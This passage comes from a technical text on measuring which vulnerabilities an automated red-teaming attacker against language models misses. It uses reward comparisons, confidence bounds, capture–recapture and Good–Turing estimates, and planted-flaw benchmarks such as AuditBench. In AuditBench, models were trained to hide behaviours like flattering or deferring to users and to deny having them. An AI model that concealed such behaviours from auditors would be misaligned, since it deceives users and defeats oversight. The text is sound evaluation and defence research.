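5. Calculate its probability under the reference model, to see how rarely the attacker would have written it at the start.

The fourth step distinguishes bad weights from a limit of the weighted sum itself. Suppose the attacker trained with a weight of 0.8 on harm and settled on attack A, which is severe but unrealistic and earns a reward of 0.78. Attack B, which is realistic but mostly harmless, is also available.

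| Missed attack (harm, realism) | Its reward | What the comparison suggests |
|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.50) | 0.82 | The search failed, because this attack earns more than A |
| (0.60, 0.60) | 0.60 | The weights were wrong for it, because it wins at 0.5 |
| (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 | No weights would have selected it |

The last result shows only that the weighted sum would have been an obstacle. If the reference model almost never writes the attack, the search might have missed it under any rule. The comparison also requires scores for individual attacks, so published averages aren't enough. If the reward is based on novelty, the developer needs the scores as they were at that point in training.

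### Success in each category

The search for vulnerabilities the attacker missed starts where it found nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that failing to identify risks doesn't mean they are low, and that the range of risks a red team covers depends on its members, instructions, tools and number of attempts.

An overall success rate can hide both strong and weak categories. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tested the software that lets a language model act as an agent. Attacks succeeded less often overall against one security-focused system than against two less protected ones, but for certain kinds of risk they succeeded more often against it than against either of the others.

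A category's rate is imprecise when the category has few test cases. *SIR* (2026) divides 50 test cases among seven categories, and some contain only two to four, so one outcome changes the rate by 25 to 50 percentage points. Testing one goal on many models doesn't solve this. *AMT-X* (2026) used a single goal to represent each category and notes that its results therefore describe resistance to that goal, not to the whole category.

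A category with no successes should come with an upper limit. If an attacker fails in all $n$ independent attempts, the highest success rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If an attacker fails on every independent attempt, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 26% after 10 attempts and about 1% after 300. This limit applies only to that attacker, and is little evidence of how often an attacker using a different strategy in the same category would succeed.

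An attacker may also miss vulnerabilities in a category where it has some successes. Hu and colleagues note that, with a fixed budget, an attacker may increase coverage by relying on a few effective strategies and topics. Evaluators should therefore count strategies within each category. They should also check how many successes are repeatable, as the student project on coverage weights did with its "reliable" cells. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) has experts check a sample of successes and measures how often a weakness can be triggered again.

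Diversity indices are a poor substitute for such counts. *ASPIRE* (2026) measures diversity as the probability that two findings belong to different types, and acknowledges that this index responds little to rare types. If an attacker's successes are spread evenly over ten types, the index is 0.9000. Adding an eleventh type that makes up 0.1% of successes raises it to only 0.9002.

### Attacks from other methods

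A more direct test is to attack the same model with a different method. Any success in a category where the trained attacker found nothing is a confirmed miss. The number of these misses is a lower bound on the total, because the other method will also miss some vulnerabilities.

The two methods need comparable budgets. In one test by He and colleagues, ready-made attacks hijacked a model hardened with an earlier defence in about 0.5% of cases, while an automated search hijacked it in 30%. But the search could make up to 248 attempts at each task, stopping at the first success. If attempts were independent, a 0.14% chance of success on each would produce that 30%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) recommends defining in advance, under a stated threat model, what a success rate is meant to estimate. Here, the threat model would include the number of attempts.

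Two attackers that start from the same language model, train with the same judge and use the same list of strategies are likely to miss many of the same vulnerabilities. A second method is more useful if it differs from the first in as many of these ways as possible, and people should write some of the attacks.

### Estimating the total from overlap

When two attackers have searched the same target independently, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many vulnerabilities both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), software engineers have used it to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, treating each inspector's list as one capture. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies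 it to incomplete records of what AI agents did.

Suppose one attacker finds 20 vulnerability types, another finds 15, and 10 types are on both lists. The second attacker found half of the first attacker's types. If it also found half of all the types that exist, the total is twice 15:

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the lists and $m$ is the overlap. Together the attackers found 25 different types, so the estimate is that both missed five. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small samples, gives almost the same answer:

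$$\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1 = \frac{21 \times 16}{11} - 1 \approx 29.5$$

The usual formula gives the estimate a standard error of about 3.4, so any total from 25 to about 36 is plausible even if all the assumptions hold.

The estimated 30 types probably don't include every vulnerability. The calculation assumes that the two attackers find types independently. If both use a judge that can't recognise privacy leaks, those leaks appear on neither list, and the estimate stays at 30 however many types of leak there are. It also leaves out any strategy that neither attacker's starting model ever writes.

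The estimate is also too low if some types are harder to find than others. Suppose there are 50 types. Each attacker has a 70% chance of finding each of 20 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of 30 hard ones, and the attackers work independently. On average, each finds 17 types and they share about 10.1, which gives an estimate of about 29. Easy types dominate both lists, so the attackers agree more than they would if all types were equally hard. *Analysis of a capture-recapture estimator for the size of populations* (2011) warns against trusting the simple formula in this situation.

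Other errors make the estimate too high. If a developer rewards the second attacker for avoiding the first one's findings, the overlap shrinks and the estimated total grows. False findings also raise the estimate. Suppose five entries on each list in the example are mistakes by the judge, and no mistake is on both lists. The real lists then have 15 and 10 types with 10 in common, and the estimate falls from 30 to 15. The estimate also depends on how finely someone divides attacks into types, because two similar tricks count as an overlap only if they have the same label.

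Using more attackers helps because some pairs may overlap much more than others, which would show that their searches aren't independent. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for software inspections at four inspectors. But extra attackers can't reveal a blind spot that all of them share. If shared blind spots are the main worry, it is safest to check the findings for mistakes and then treat the overlap estimate as a rough minimum.

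### What types seen only once can reveal

A single attacker's record also contains some information about what it hasn't found. If many types have appeared only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared yet. The Good–Turing estimate, which *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) traces to wartime work on the Enigma cipher, makes this precise. If an attacker makes $n$ attempts and $f_1$ types of success have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new type is about

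$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

If an attacker has made 2,000 attempts and found six vulnerability types exactly once, the chance that its next attempt finds a new type is about 0.3% (six divided by 2,000). For an attacker with 15 types seen once in 500 attempts, the chance is about 3%, ten times as high. A developer with several attackers can use these estimates to decide which one to run next.

This estimate is a probability under one attacker, and it doesn't show how many types are missing or how serious they are. For example, an attacker trained on a weighted sum with a small KL penalty ($\beta = 0.01$) writes C about 0.03% of the time, so about three in four samples of 1,000 attacks contain no C. If A and B each appear hundreds of times in such a sample, no type has appeared only once, and the estimated chance of finding something new is zero. That estimate is almost correct for this attacker, even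 though the sample is missing C, one of the three weaknesses.

Estimating the number of missing types requires a further step. Chao's estimator uses the number of types seen once and the number seen twice, $f_2$:

$$\text{unseen types} \approx \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

If six types have been seen once and three have been seen twice, Chao's estimator suggests at least six unseen types. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026), which applies such estimators to small samples of language-model output, notes that Chao's estimator is meant for the total number of types. It therefore overestimates how many new types will appear in the next few samples.

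Both estimates depend heavily on findings that appeared only once, which are also the most likely to be mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026) considers a scorer that flags 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless responses. If only 5% of attempts really succeed, about six out of seven reported successes are false. In the example above, if three of the six types seen once are false, Chao's estimate drops from six unseen types to 1.5. An evaluator should therefore rerun every attack of a type seen only once and have a person check it before calculating either estimate.

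The formulas also assume that the attacker doesn't change between attempts, so they need a sample from a frozen attacker, not the training record.

### Planted flaws

To know exactly what an attacker missed, researchers have to plant the flaws themselves. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An investigator, a version of Claude with a set of tools, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. They repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

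With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With summaries of conversations from Petri, the auditing tool described earlier, it succeeded in 30.9%. This small overall difference concealed large ones:

| Hidden behaviour | Ordinary chat | With Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring to users | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Concern for animal welfare | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

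The investigator had no trained reward, so reward weights can't explain what it missed. Sheshadri and colleagues point instead to Petri's default scenarios, which mostly involve opportunities for high-stakes sabotage.

Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The best tool found the planted behaviour in 58.0% of runs overall, but in more than 80% when the models had learned it from documents describing it. Models that had learned it from example conversations were much harder to audit. A benchmark with only one kind of planted flaw could therefore misrepresent an attacker's coverage. A benchmark also needs a fair number of flaws, because an attacker that finds seven out of ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

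### Isolating the combination rule

Apparently nobody has yet run an experiment to settle how much the weighted sum itself contributes to these misses. Tava provides a partial model for one. Before comparing runs, Tava listed six possible causes of narrowing and the results expected from each, then changed one part of the training at a time. A similar experiment on the combination rule should keep the scores, starting attacker, target and number of attempts the same, and change only how the training program combines the scores.

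The target could have three planted flaws with the scores of A, B and C. Harmless stand-ins would work, such as having the target reveal a different code word for each of three kinds of request. A program can recognise the code words exactly and look up each flaw's harm and realism scores in a table, which removes errors by the judge.

The developer then runs the experiment with two versions of C that differ only in their harm score. Both have a realism score of 0.45. C cannot win under any weights when its harm score is 0.45, but at 0.70 it beats A and B if the weight on harm is between about 0.45 and 0.58. C is equally hard to find in both versions, since only its score has changed.

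Suppose the starting attacker writes C in 1% of its attacks and A and B equally often otherwise. With equal weights and $\beta = 0.02$, the optimal policies would write C this often:

| Combination rule | C's harm score is 0.45 | C's harm score is 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.02% | 11% |
| Product | 69% | 99.8% |

The exact figures depend on $\beta$, but the direction of the change doesn't. Because the two rules produce rewards on different scales, the developer should adjust the penalty until both attackers move about equally far from the starting model. If linearity is the problem, the sum should make C rarer in the first case and more common in the second, while the product should make it more common in both. If C becomes rarer under both rules in both cases, the training process is probably the cause. An attacker trained on the product will tend to stop finding A and B, so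 the developer should report results for all three flaws.

Testing a claim about every set of weights takes more than one set. Five weights, two rules, two positions for C and five random seeds would take 100 runs. Five seeds can show a very large effect. If C becomes more common in four or five of the product runs at a given weight and in none of the sum runs, the difference is unlikely to be chance. Reliably distinguishing a rise in 80% of runs from a rise in 30% would take at least 15 seeds for each rule.

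Another set of runs should start from an attacker that already writes C in, say, 20% of its attacks. If the weighted sum still eliminates C when C's harm score is 0.45 but not when it is 0.70, the attacker's failure to find C can't be the explanation.

At a starting rate of 1%, C would appear about 15 times in the first batch of 1,536 attacks under either rule. A team that saved every success would find it immediately, even if the attacker later stopped producing it during training. The weighted sum matters more for discovery when C is so rare that the attacker has to reach it through weaker attacks of the same kind. A second version of the target should therefore make C extremely rare at first and include these weaker attacks, with scores that rise gradually towards C's.

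Planted flaws can show that the problem occurs in training, but not how common it is on real targets. To estimate that, a developer could collect successful attacks on a real model from many different methods, score them all with one judge, and calculate which types are unsupported, meaning that a mixture of other types beats them on every score. Each type needs repeated measurements, because small errors can change whether it counts as unsupported. Records from attackers trained on weighted sums would not be enough, since those attackers are least likely to have written the unsupported types. If very few types are unsupported, the combination rule can't explain many misses. If many are, the developer can train new attackers with a sum and with a product, and compare how often each finds these types and equally rare types that a weighted sum can select.
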